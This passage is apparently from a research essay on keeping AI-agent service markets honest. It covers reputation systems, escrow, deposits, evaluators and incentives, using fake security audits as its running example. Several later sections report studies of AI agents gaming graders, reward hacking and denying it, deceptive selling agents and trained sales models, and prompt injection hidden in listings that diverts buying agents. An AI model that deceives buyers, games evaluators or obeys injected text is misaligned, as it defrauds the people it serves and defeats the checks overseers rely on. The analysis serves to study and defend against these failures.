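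In each round, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation. It can buy one car or pass. If it buys, it learns the car's true condition and can then vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the dishonest identities falls below 0.3, the operator retires that identity and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8.

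Fraud is expensive for the buyers. A car in poor condition is worth $5,000 to them, so a buyer that pays $42,500 for one it believes is in mint condition loses $37,500.

All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When three of the twelve identities were dishonest, fraud brought in less than 5% of all revenue. When nine were dishonest, it brought in 10% to 17%, far below the dishonest operator's 75% share of the identities. The buyers limited fraud partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per round with three dishonest identities to six with nine.

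Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations and dishonest identities sank to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't consistently use this difference. If they had bought only from sellers above 0.9, they would have avoided most of the fraud, including fraud by new identities, which start at 0.8. However, honest sellers also start at 0.8, so some buyers would have to buy from them before they could pass 0.9.

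Karten and colleagues then gave the Gemini buyers a more sceptical prompt, with instructions to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed condition, to weigh the seller's reputation and their own past purchases, and to buy nothing if no offer looked like good value. With six dishonest identities, the share of revenue going to fraud fell by about 30%, and the amount of trade hardly changed. The buyers had been losing heavily and now lost only slightly.

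The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning to act as a sceptical buyer. The share of fraudulent listings it detected rose from 88% to 92%. This gain is small compared with the variation during training, when the rate moved between 87% and 95%, but the number of dishonest identities also rose from three to about seven in that time. The trained buyer still bought from 11% of the fraudulent sellers it encountered, and it never faced a fraudster that was also learning.

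This experiment was easier for buyers than a market for audits would be, because a buyer discovers that a car is bad as soon as it owns it. A client who can't recognise a fake audit would give it a good rating, and the dishonest sellers' reputations might never fall. On the other hand, the rules made cheating easier, because new identities were free and started with a reputation of 0.8.

### Defences and what they cost

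#### Accepting ratings only from paying customers

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. The optional proofs of payment don't meet this standard because the registry doesn't check them. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the 770 ratings that included a proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

The proofs are hard to check when a payment alone doesn't show which provider it was for. In the researchers' data, 669 ratings on Base referred to a specific x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone into the same shared escrow contract. A marketplace would have to publish a reliable record linking each deposit to its job and provider.

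Even a perfect check wouldn't prevent an operator from buying its own services. The operator can send the same $10 around a loop of wallets, as in the circular x402 payments on Base, and post a rating from a different wallet each time. That $10 is enough to fake fifty paying customers. Giving larger payments more weight doesn't solve this, because the operator can send a larger sum around the same loop.

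Self-payment costs the operator money if the marketplace keeps part of each payment. With a 5% fee, fifty fake sales at $10 each cost $25. That is enough to deter a faker if buyers catch every fake audit, because an established name is then worth only $9 to the faker. If buyers catch one in ten, the name is worth about $47, and the $25 is still worth spending. The fee also takes 50 cents of an honest auditor's $2 profit on every sale.

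#### Averages that are harder to move

A median is much harder to move than a plain average, because an attacker needs about as many ratings as everyone else combined. Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting each reviewer's influence. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

These measures would stop a single absurd rating from ruining an agent's score, but they work only if most ratings are honest. An attacker would need to add about 1,552 ratings to control the median rating of the agent that already has that many. At median costs, this would take roughly $85 on Ethereum and $4 on Base. The attacker could get around a limit per reviewer by opening more wallets.

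Xiong and colleagues propose that reviewers whose wallets were funded from the same source should together have only as much influence as one reviewer. An attacker would then need many separate sources of money, which are harder to set up than wallets. But honest reviewers who withdrew their coins from the same exchange would also have to share one reviewer's influence.

#### Separate records for different work

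A good record can mislead a buyer even if every rating is genuine. Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a system that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each card also shows how thoroughly someone checked the results.

In AgentReputation's example, two agents are candidates to audit a program that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security jobs, which only automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single score would probably favour the first agent because of its longer record and higher success rate. AgentReputation ignores the debugging work and favours the second, because its audits passed a more demanding check.

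This would make it harder for a provider to build a record on cheap, easy jobs and then use it to sell fake audits. It would also make Sybil ratings less useful, since a wallet can post a score for a fraction of a cent but an expert review takes work. The protection disappears if the reviewers are fake or cooperate with the provider. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random, but that doesn't help much if one operator controls most of the pool.

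The system is a proposal that its designers haven't tested. It would also leave more agents without a useful record, because an honest agent that moves from debugging to auditing would have to build a new one.

#### Trust networks

A trust network limits how much money fake identities can collect, rather than trying to identify them. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed for open AI markets, applies this idea to payments. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others. A buyer can pay a provider only if enough unused trust runs from one to the other, directly or through agents in between.

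In one example, a malicious agent, B, controls several fake identities. Only two trust links lead from honest agents into B's group, and each has a capacity of 10. B can create thousands more identities and let them trust one another for 1,000 each. But every payment from an honest buyer has to use one of the two links, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 in total at risk with the group at once.

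If the units are dollars, the group can sell two $10 audits before the links are full. What happens next depends on the buyers' feedback:

- After a complaint, the trust used for that payment is gone for good. Two complaints close both links.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, the trust becomes available again.
- After praise, the trust becomes available again and the buyer also gains a direct link to the provider, with a capacity equal to the payment.

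Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under AgentValve, 10,000 identities together could collect no more than one. They could collect 10,000 times as much as one under two simple rules that let payments grow with an agent's positive ratings or reported sales.

The limit caps the money at risk at any one time, not total losses. If five buyers praise fake audits they believe are real, the group gains five new links and its limit rises from $20 to $70. If buyers post nothing, the group can use the same trust again. AgentValve therefore solves the problem of fake raters but still depends on real buyers to recognise bad work, which they can't do with most audits.

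A malicious buyer could also make false complaints to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by making outsiders pay honest providers before they earn any trust. If no path has more than six links, every dollar that attackers pay to honest agents lets them destroy at most five dollars of trust. Attackers can also tie up trust temporarily by making payments and withholding feedback until the deadline, and the design doesn't yet prevent that.

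Honest newcomers pay for much of this protection. A new provider has no incoming trust, so it has to buy some from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents the system assumes are honest from the start. The fee is non-refundable and equals the trust it buys. A provider has to pay $10 to sell its first $10 audit, and at a profit of $2 per honest audit, it needs five audits to earn that back. A cheat that pays the same fee makes $9 on a fake audit, so it loses $1 overall if the buyer complains. If the buyer is satisfied, the cheat can keep selling.

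Trust can also be missing where buyers need it. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The network couldn't carry 44 of them by any route. Larger artificial networks with more links carried nearly all payments when the routing limits were generous, but a new market would probably be sparse, like the test network.

Using AgentValve on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents per payment in common cases. That is reasonable for a $10 audit, but not for the typical x402 payment of less than ten cents.

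The market still depends on whoever chooses the TrustRoots, because the limit on fake identities would no longer hold if one of the TrustRoots secretly belonged to an attacker. This is true even though the TrustRoots don't approve each provider and nobody needs an operator's permission to join after the launch.

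## Escrow, deposits and paid evaluators

When reputation is too weak to keep a provider honest, a market can put money at risk instead. Escrow holds back the payment until an evaluator accepts the work. A stake is a deposit that the provider must post, and confiscating it after misconduct is called slashing. Both escrow and stakes can deter a provider that is about to retire or change its name, because neither relies on the promise of future business. Both require an evaluator who can tell good work from bad.

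### What escrow changes

Escrow prevents a provider from collecting $10 for a security audit it never delivers, because even a careless evaluator will notice that there is no report. The provider can still submit a fake audit, produced for $1 instead of the $8 a real one costs.

Suppose the evaluator accepts every honest audit and rejects a share q of fakes. An honest audit earns $2 and a fake one earns 10(1 − q) − 1 on average, so honesty pays when

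2 ≥ 9 − 10q,

which means that the evaluator has to reject at least 70% of fakes. Reputation alone required buyers to catch only 39% at this price, because a provider they caught lost $18 of future business and not just one payment. If the provider stands to lose both, 25% is enough.

The evaluator also has to decide before the provider receives its $10. A break-in might expose the fake six months later, but that would be too late to withhold the payment.

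Escrow also gives buyers a new way to cheat. A buying agent that acts as its own evaluator could read an honest report, reject it, take back the $10 and still use the report to fix the flaws. A sensible provider will therefore insist on an outside evaluator, and someone has to pay that evaluator.

### How large the deposit must be

A deposit increases what the provider loses when the evaluator rejects its work. Call the deposit S, and suppose the evaluator also wrongly rejects a share e of honest audits. Faking saves $7 but raises the chance of losing both the payment and the deposit from e to q. Honesty therefore pays when

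(q − e)(10 + S) ≥ 7.

| Share of fakes rejected | Deposit needed if no honest work is rejected | Deposit needed if 5% of honest work is rejected | Honest provider's average profit in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0 | $0.77 | $1.46 |
| 50% | $4 | $5.56 | $1.22 |
| 20% | $25 | $36.67 | −$0.33 |
| 10% | $60 | $130 | −$5.00 |

In the bottom two rows, the deposit deters fakers but also drives out honest providers, who wrongly lose it too often. An honest provider breaks even only if e(10 + S) is at most $2. Meeting both conditions requires q to be at least 4.5 times e. If the evaluator can't distinguish fakes from honest work that well, no deposit can both deter fakers and let honest providers break even on a $10 audit.

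At 5% interest a year, locking up a $60 deposit for a day costs the provider less than a cent. But if the market holds the deposit for six months in case of a break-in, the interest comes to $1.50, most of the $2 profit. A provider that sells a hundred audits a day would then have about $1.1 million locked up at any time.

Deposits also favour providers with capital. AgentReputation, designed by Chishti and colleagues, would require larger deposits from agents with little relevant evidence behind them. A deposit is a milder barrier than a non-refundable entry fee, but a small honest operator may still be unable to raise the money.

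### Deposits and the temptation to steal

Gatta and colleagues add deposits to their model of a provider that can use its good reputation to commit one large theft. The provider must lock up a fixed share of the money it handles and loses that share if it steals.

For the agent that handles $10,000 per period with a discount factor β of 0.90, theft was worth $7,000 and all future fees $6,000. If the marketplace requires a 20% deposit, theft is worth $2,000 less, or $5,000. If each dollar locked up costs the agent 3 cents per period, honest work costs an extra $60 per period, or $600 in present value, so it's worth $5,400. The agent therefore stays honest. A deposit of just over 14% would have been enough, but an agent that ignored the future would need to lock up about 66%.

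In general, each extra dollar of deposit reduces the value of theft by $1 and the value of honest work by a/(1 − β), where a is the cost per period of locking up a dollar. The deposit reduces the value of theft more than the value of honest work only if a is below 1 − β. In that case, a larger deposit also makes temptation grow less with reputation. If a is above 1 − β, the effect reverses, and a larger deposit can make theft more tempting for a busy provider.

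Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change very slowly, raising the deposit never enlarges the set of situations in which stealing pays. This relies on their assumption that a is smaller than the fee. If a is above 1 − β, the fee must be too, so the future fees on a dollar of business are worth more than the dollar. A busy provider may be more tempted to steal than it was with a smaller deposit, but not enough to do it. When they solved the full model numerically, larger deposits generally shrank the set as well. They leave open what happens if deposits cost so much that they use up the whole fee.

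Deposits may also lead honest providers to do worse work. A deposit makes each additional customer less profitable, so the provider has less reason to win customers by improving its score. In the version of the model where everyone stays honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and can reduce it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. Paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses would reduce the burden.

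### Evaluators who take bribes or don't check

All these calculations treat q and e as fixed, but the evaluator is usually another self-interested party, and often another AI agent.

Suppose an evaluator earns $3 per decision and a proper check costs it $2, leaving a profit of $1. The provider saves $7 by faking the audit, so it can afford to offer the evaluator a bribe much larger than that profit. In a permissionless market, the provider's operator may not need to bribe anyone, because it can run the evaluator itself under another name.

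A panel of randomly chosen evaluators makes this harder if no operator controls half or more of the evaluators. An operator that controls 30% of them will hold a majority on a panel of three about 22% of the time. At 60%, it will hold a majority about 65% of the time, compared with a 60% chance of controlling a single evaluator. The market could also require deposits from evaluators, but someone would have to decide when an evaluator should lose its deposit.

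An honest evaluator may still not bother to check. This is the verifier's dilemma, which *It Takes Two* (2024) traces to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues on blockchains. Checking takes effort, and if almost all the work is good, an evaluator that approves everything is almost always right. When there are several evaluators, each can skip the check and rely on the others. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if no provider cheats and checking takes any effort, the evaluator's best strategy is to approve work without checking it. Once providers realise this, faking work becomes profitable again.

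The market could instead pay evaluators for catching fakes. *opML* (2024), a system for running AI models with disputes settled on a blockchain, works out the result as a game. If a check costs C, catching a cheat earns R and missing one costs the evaluator L, the provider cheats with probability

C/(R + L).

If checking an audit costs an evaluator $2, catching a fake earns $20, and missing one costs nothing, one audit in ten will be fake. If fakes were any rarer, the expected reward for checking would be less than $2, and evaluators would stop checking.

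The provider's deposit doesn't appear in this formula. A larger deposit deters faking at first, but evaluators then find fewer fakes and check less, until faking is as common as before. The deposit reduces faking in the long run only if part of it goes to the evaluator as a larger reward. But an evaluator that earns $20 for each rejection has a reason to reject honest work.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes a way to settle disputes over calculations. Anyone can challenge a result, the two sides follow a fixed procedure to determine who is right, and a smart contract applies the rewards and penalties, so a false accuser loses. This works because a calculation has a right answer, but no such procedure can establish whether an auditor was careful.

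A market could also plant known fakes among the real jobs, so that checking pays even when every provider is honest. In the example, one job in ten would have to be planted, which at $20 per catch adds $2 to the cost of the average job. Evaluators must not find out which jobs are planted, and the market would need someone it trusts to plant them.

### Juries paid for agreeing

*It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction, a family of methods that pay evaluators according to how their reports relate to one another's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The simplest version pays jurors for voting with the majority.

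Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, is the best-known example. It draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, with better odds for larger deposits. Jurors in the majority share the fee, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whichever answer stands out, and Kleros's designers expect that answer to be the true one.

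When jurors can't judge an audit, "looks fine" may be the more obvious vote. If most audits pass, a juror who votes to pass everything without reading it will usually be in the majority. Jurors that run on the same AI model will also tend to agree, including when they are wrong.

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published a bribery argument that he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose jurors earn $1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The provider of a fake audit promises $1.10 to every juror who votes "pass", but only if the majority votes "fail".

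| Juror's vote | Earnings if the majority votes "pass" | Earnings if the majority votes "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | $0 | $1.00 |
| Pass, without the bribe | $1.00 | $0 |
| Pass, with the bribe | $1.00 | $1.10 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by voting "pass", however the others vote. If every juror reasons this way, they all vote "pass", the condition for the bribe is never met and the provider pays nothing. The provider only has to make the promise credible, for instance by putting the money in a smart contract. Where jurors can lose deposits, the promised bribe has to cover that loss too.

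Kleros lets the losing side appeal to larger juries, so the briber needs enough money to make the promise to each of them. Jurors who own a lot of the token also have a reason to protect the court's reputation. These defences are reasonable for a dispute over a large sum. But a jury of three at $1 each already costs $3 of the $4 the firm gains from an honest audit, so nobody is likely to pay for several rounds of appeals.

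### Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI services according to evaluators' scores. Each of its "subnets" is a marketplace for one kind of service, such as answering prompts, translation or file storage. Providers (called miners) do the work, and evaluators (called validators) score it. Both are paid in newly created tokens, not directly by customers. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), miners get 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers get another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

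The network combines the scores by a rule called Yuma Consensus. Validators' votes count in proportion to their stake, which includes tokens that others have placed behind them. For each provider, the rule finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts every score above it down to that level. Suppose three validators score one provider:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score given | Score counted |
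|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 25% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Evaluator C, who may be a friend of the provider, gives it a score of 1.0. No other evaluator supports a score above 0.6, so the rule counts C's score as 0.6, which lowers the provider's weighted score from 0.665 to 0.565. The provider's share of the payment is its weighted score divided by the total for all providers. If A also gave 1.0, A and C would together hold 65% of the stake, and the rule would count both scores in full.

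Validators earn more when they have a larger stake and when, over time, they favour the providers that the whole subnet ends up rewarding. This discourages eccentric scores, but it also rewards copying. A validator that copies the others' published scores can earn as much as an honest validator with the same stake, and it saves the cost of testing. Bittensor has introduced a feature that hides scores for a while, so that copies are out of date. This helps only if the providers' quality changes quickly enough to make old scores wrong.

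Lui and Sun tested whether payment rose with quality, using 6.7 million daily wallet records from March 2023 to February 2025. They calculated correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Among providers, payment had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with performance across subnets, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with the provider's own stake. Among validators, payment had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance and 0.8 to 0.95 with stake.

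Lui and Sun conclude that rewards on Bittensor depend mainly on stake and only weakly on quality. This is expected for validators, because the consensus rule pays them by stake. The result for providers is harder to interpret, because the rule doesn't use their own stake. The correlation between their stake and rewards may partly arise because well-paid providers keep their earnings staked. The measure of quality, "performance", is a trust score that comes from the validators. If they all copied one another, a provider could have a perfect score and do poor work. The data therefore give little support to the idea that Bittensor pays for quality, but they don't measure how good the services were.

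Control over the scores was also concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile wallet, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets. The study ends just before an upgrade on 13 February 2025 that changed how the network values subnets, so concentration may be different now.

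### AI models as evaluators

The verifier's dilemma is less serious when checking is cheap, and an AI model can read an audit report for a few cents. In *opML*'s formula, cutting the cost of a check from $2 to 10 cents reduces the share of fakes from 10% to 0.5%, if the cheaper check still detects them.

Providers will try to get fake reports past the evaluator. If a provider knows which model will judge its report, it can run the same model privately and rewrite the fake until it passes. It can also hide instructions to the evaluator in the text. Chishti and colleagues recommend generating new tests for each job, since agents can learn to pass familiar tests without being competent.

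AI agents already game their graders even when no payment is at stake, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. Most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own AI reviewer.

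*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In one condition, which resembles escrow with an automatic test, Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated, so rejection wasn't much of a deterrent.

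This could matter for markets that publish completed work so that others can check it, because providers would also see which tricks went undetected. However, these agents were teammates sharing a record, and they had no deposits to lose.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported the worst results, which were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

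Buyers would prefer a provider that runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, but they often can't verify which model a provider uses. An operator has no reason to pay more for an honest model if the evaluator accepts work that a cheaper one cheated on. The low rates show that developers can build capable agents that rarely cheat, at least in these scenarios. Gray Swan's test doesn't show whether those agents would stay honest if their operators told them to maximise income.

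Testers can better detect when an agent exploits a loophole if they control the task. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. The paper instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. An evaluator could do the same in a trial job, but an agent that avoids the planted loophole may still use one that nobody planted.

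### Paying for outcomes

A market could wait and pay for the results of work instead of judging the work itself. *Market Intermediaries* (Meaning Alignment Institute, 2025) proposes an AI intermediary that would ask users what they want, group those with similar needs, and negotiate contracts with a minimum and a maximum price. Confident providers would accept a wider gap between the two. The intermediary would later measure the results and pay providers accordingly, and it would arrange finance or insurance for them while they wait.

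Contracts that tie payment to outcomes already exist. Some airlines pay for maintenance according to whether the aircraft can fly on schedule, and cloud companies tie payments to the share of time their servers are running. *Market Intermediaries* observes that these contracts have spread only where the outcome is easy to quantify and cheap to assess, and neither side knows much more than the other. It argues that AI can extend them to vaguer outcomes by interviewing users.

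For the audit, the natural outcome to base payment on is whether anyone breaks in. Suppose hackers break into 5% of honestly audited systems within a year, and 20% of those with a fake audit. Faking saves the provider $7 and raises the risk by 15 percentage points, so a break-in has to cost the provider about $46.67 to cancel the gain. To keep an honest provider's average payment at $10, the intermediary would pay $12.33 if there is no break-in, and the provider would owe $34.33 if there is one. Paying by outcome therefore still requires a deposit, or some other way to collect from the provider a year later.

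Pooling results from many users reduces the effect of luck. Among 400 client firms, about 20 should have break-ins if the provider does every audit honestly, and about 80 if it fakes them all, a difference that chance could hardly explain. No single firm could learn this from its own experience. But break-ins also depend on what the firms do, since some won't fix the problems an audit reports.

The proposal could do most to support the premise that what users will pay for matches what is good for them. An intermediary could base the pay of the agent that writes an endless serial on whether readers are glad a month later that they read it. If the reader who slept badly regrets reading it, that reader would then cost the agent money instead of bringing in $30.

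The intermediary would have to measure this, and the proposal describes some ways the measurement could go wrong. In its example of car repairs, garages might bribe customers to give false reports, and customers might be tempted to misreport too. It calls for intermediaries to be audited non-profits that compete for users and publish their methods. That would reduce the motive to favour providers, but users would still need to know which intermediary measures well. Providers would also learn what the interviewer rewards. An agent paid when readers report that they are glad could earn more by writing better stories, or by ending every episode with an attempt to persuade readers that the night was well spent.

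## What competition between agents rewards

Supporters of market-driven alignment expect competition to improve service and lower prices. If one provider sells a careless security audit for $10, another can sell a careful one at that price and take its customers. This works only if the buying agent looks at enough offers to find the better one, compares them by what matters to its user, and resists persuasion. Otherwise, providers will compete on whatever does influence the agent's choice.

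In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to be good at searching markets. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and read every review, while a person has time for only a few. But Shahidi and colleagues caution that even if each user gains from adopting an agent, the overall outcome can be poor when agents misread their users' wishes or sellers know more than buyers.

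### A hundred buyers and three hundred restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shoppers in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 buying agents each ordered a meal, choosing among 300 agents that represented Mexican restaurants. Each buying agent shopped for a customer who wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The buying agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Another version replaced the restaurants with contractors.

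A meal had value only if the restaurant had everything the customer wanted, and that value was twice the average price of the dishes. Suppose a customer wants parking and the dishes cost $12 on average. If the agent buys them for $11 from a restaurant with parking, the customer gains $13 (the $24 value minus the price). If the restaurant has no parking, the customer loses $11. Consumer welfare was the sum of these gains and losses.

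With ordinary keyword search, the better models beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities. When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

Longer lists of search results reduced welfare. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 as roughly 1,800 units to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its welfare still fell, from 1,700 with the short list to 1,350 with the long one, according to Microsoft figures quoted by DIGIT.

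Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led agents to contact unsuitable restaurants, and that the agents then accepted an early offer. Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

Taking the first offer harms the user when the fastest sellers are also the worst, but not when all the offers are equally good. An auditor that reads the firm's code before quoting a price will answer later than one that quotes $10 to everybody, so a buying agent that takes the first offer would favour the auditor that hasn't looked at the code.

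#### Which models gave in to manipulation

The researchers also put manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions. Some of it was ordinary dishonest marketing: invented awards, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning that other restaurants cause food poisoning. The rest was prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI reading it. A stronger version of the injection contained an emergency notice and an instruction not to contact named rivals.

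| Buying agent | Dishonest marketing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Moved some payments to the manipulator | Often moved all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and popularity claims worked well | Often moved all payments |

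The agents in this simulation couldn't learn from earlier purchases, and all the models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer studies have tested the same weaknesses separately.

### What newer buying agents respond to

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 mostly chose based on the hotels themselves, and more capable models chose more consistently. The crudest kind of position bias therefore seems to disappear as models improve.

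Agents may find it hard to hold out for a better offer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), selling agents could negotiate with several buyers. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort talked to 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the best one only 46.5% of the time. An agent trained for the task talked to 2.4 buyers and did better, because it delayed the sale until the best buyer had raised its offer. First offers can also affect agents that don't accept them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that a market's opening offer pulled later offers towards it, including offers from the other side of the trade.

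Persuasion also still works on many models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI shoppers pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the shopper chose it only half the time. Six of the added sentences had similar effects at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

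On a $10 audit, 21.4% is $2.14, so a provider could earn more by adding the right sentence to its listing than the $2 profit it would make from doing the audit honestly. The comparison is rough, because the products were different and the main test model was GPT-4o. Some of the sentences would also be good reasons to pay more if they were true, but the shoppers couldn't check them.

### When sellers write for AI buyers

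*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both sides of a market. The goods were real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The researchers first ran every program on all 360 questions, such as the price of a certain product, so they knew which programs could answer each one. On Amazon, the best program could answer 92% of the questions, and four programs could answer none.

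Each program had a selling agent, which saw a sample of the program's real output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each program. Its only instruction was to get its program chosen more often. Before each of 19 rounds, it could rewrite the program's description in up to 300 characters. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions and knew that all prices were equal.

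On Amazon, buyers using descriptions written by human vendors picked a program that could answer the question 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 98% for a perfect buyer. As selling agents rewrote the descriptions, all five models playing sellers claimed more and more, including data that their programs usually failed to return.

With four of the five, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. In 11 of 16 markets they did better, because competition led to longer lists of features, which helped them tell the useful programs apart.

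With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of the claims in a typical description contradicted the sample output that the agent had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike. The buyers then mostly took whichever program came first on the list. Their success fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have achieved 28%. The buyers were strong agents, but the descriptions no longer contained the information they needed.

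The useless programs gained most. Buyers never chose them when they had their original descriptions, but in the Gemini markets they won between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices counted in each market. An operator with a poor product therefore has a reason to prefer a selling agent that exaggerates. The experiment didn't test the choice of selling agent directly, because all ten sellers in a market ran on the same model.

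The sellers' honesty also depended on their instructions. When Tang and colleagues told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their programs return, the exaggeration became mild. When they told the sellers that all revenue depended on being chosen, it got worse. Sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated only mildly under both instructions. The operator chooses the model and writes the instructions, so there is no guarantee that either will favour honesty.

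Economists call a message that is free to send and can't be checked "cheap talk". If every seller wants to be chosen regardless of quality, every seller will make whatever claim works, and buyers will learn nothing from it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace publish a record of what each program actually returns. A company that runs the programs on its own computers can do this easily. In a permissionless market, each provider usually runs its own programs, so the record would have to come from customers or independent checkers.

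The test was harsher than real shopping in that buyers started each question with no memory of earlier ones and couldn't try a second program when the first returned nothing. Real buying agents could quickly learn which data programs work, though they would learn much less from buying audits.

### Training a model to win customers

Tang and colleagues used the selling models as their developers released them. An operator could also train a model on its sales, which is one way payment might shape an agent's goals. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

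For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two sales pitches from the same description. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. The researchers repeated the process with election statements and social media posts, and had GPT-4o check the texts for false claims. The table gives the results of the second version.

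| Text and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Election statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Election statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
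| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception usually rose, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

However, the effect on sales pitches was small. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different versions of the training. In the version where sales rose by 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more in relative terms although its sales hardly improved, so some of the increase may be a side effect of the training rather than something customers rewarded. Llama's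 social media posts became more accurate.

The customers chose a pitch but never received the product, so a seller could win a sale with a false claim without risking repeat business. This setup is unrealistic for watch cases but fairly close to the market for fake audits, where the buyer may never find out that the audit was fake.

### The price war

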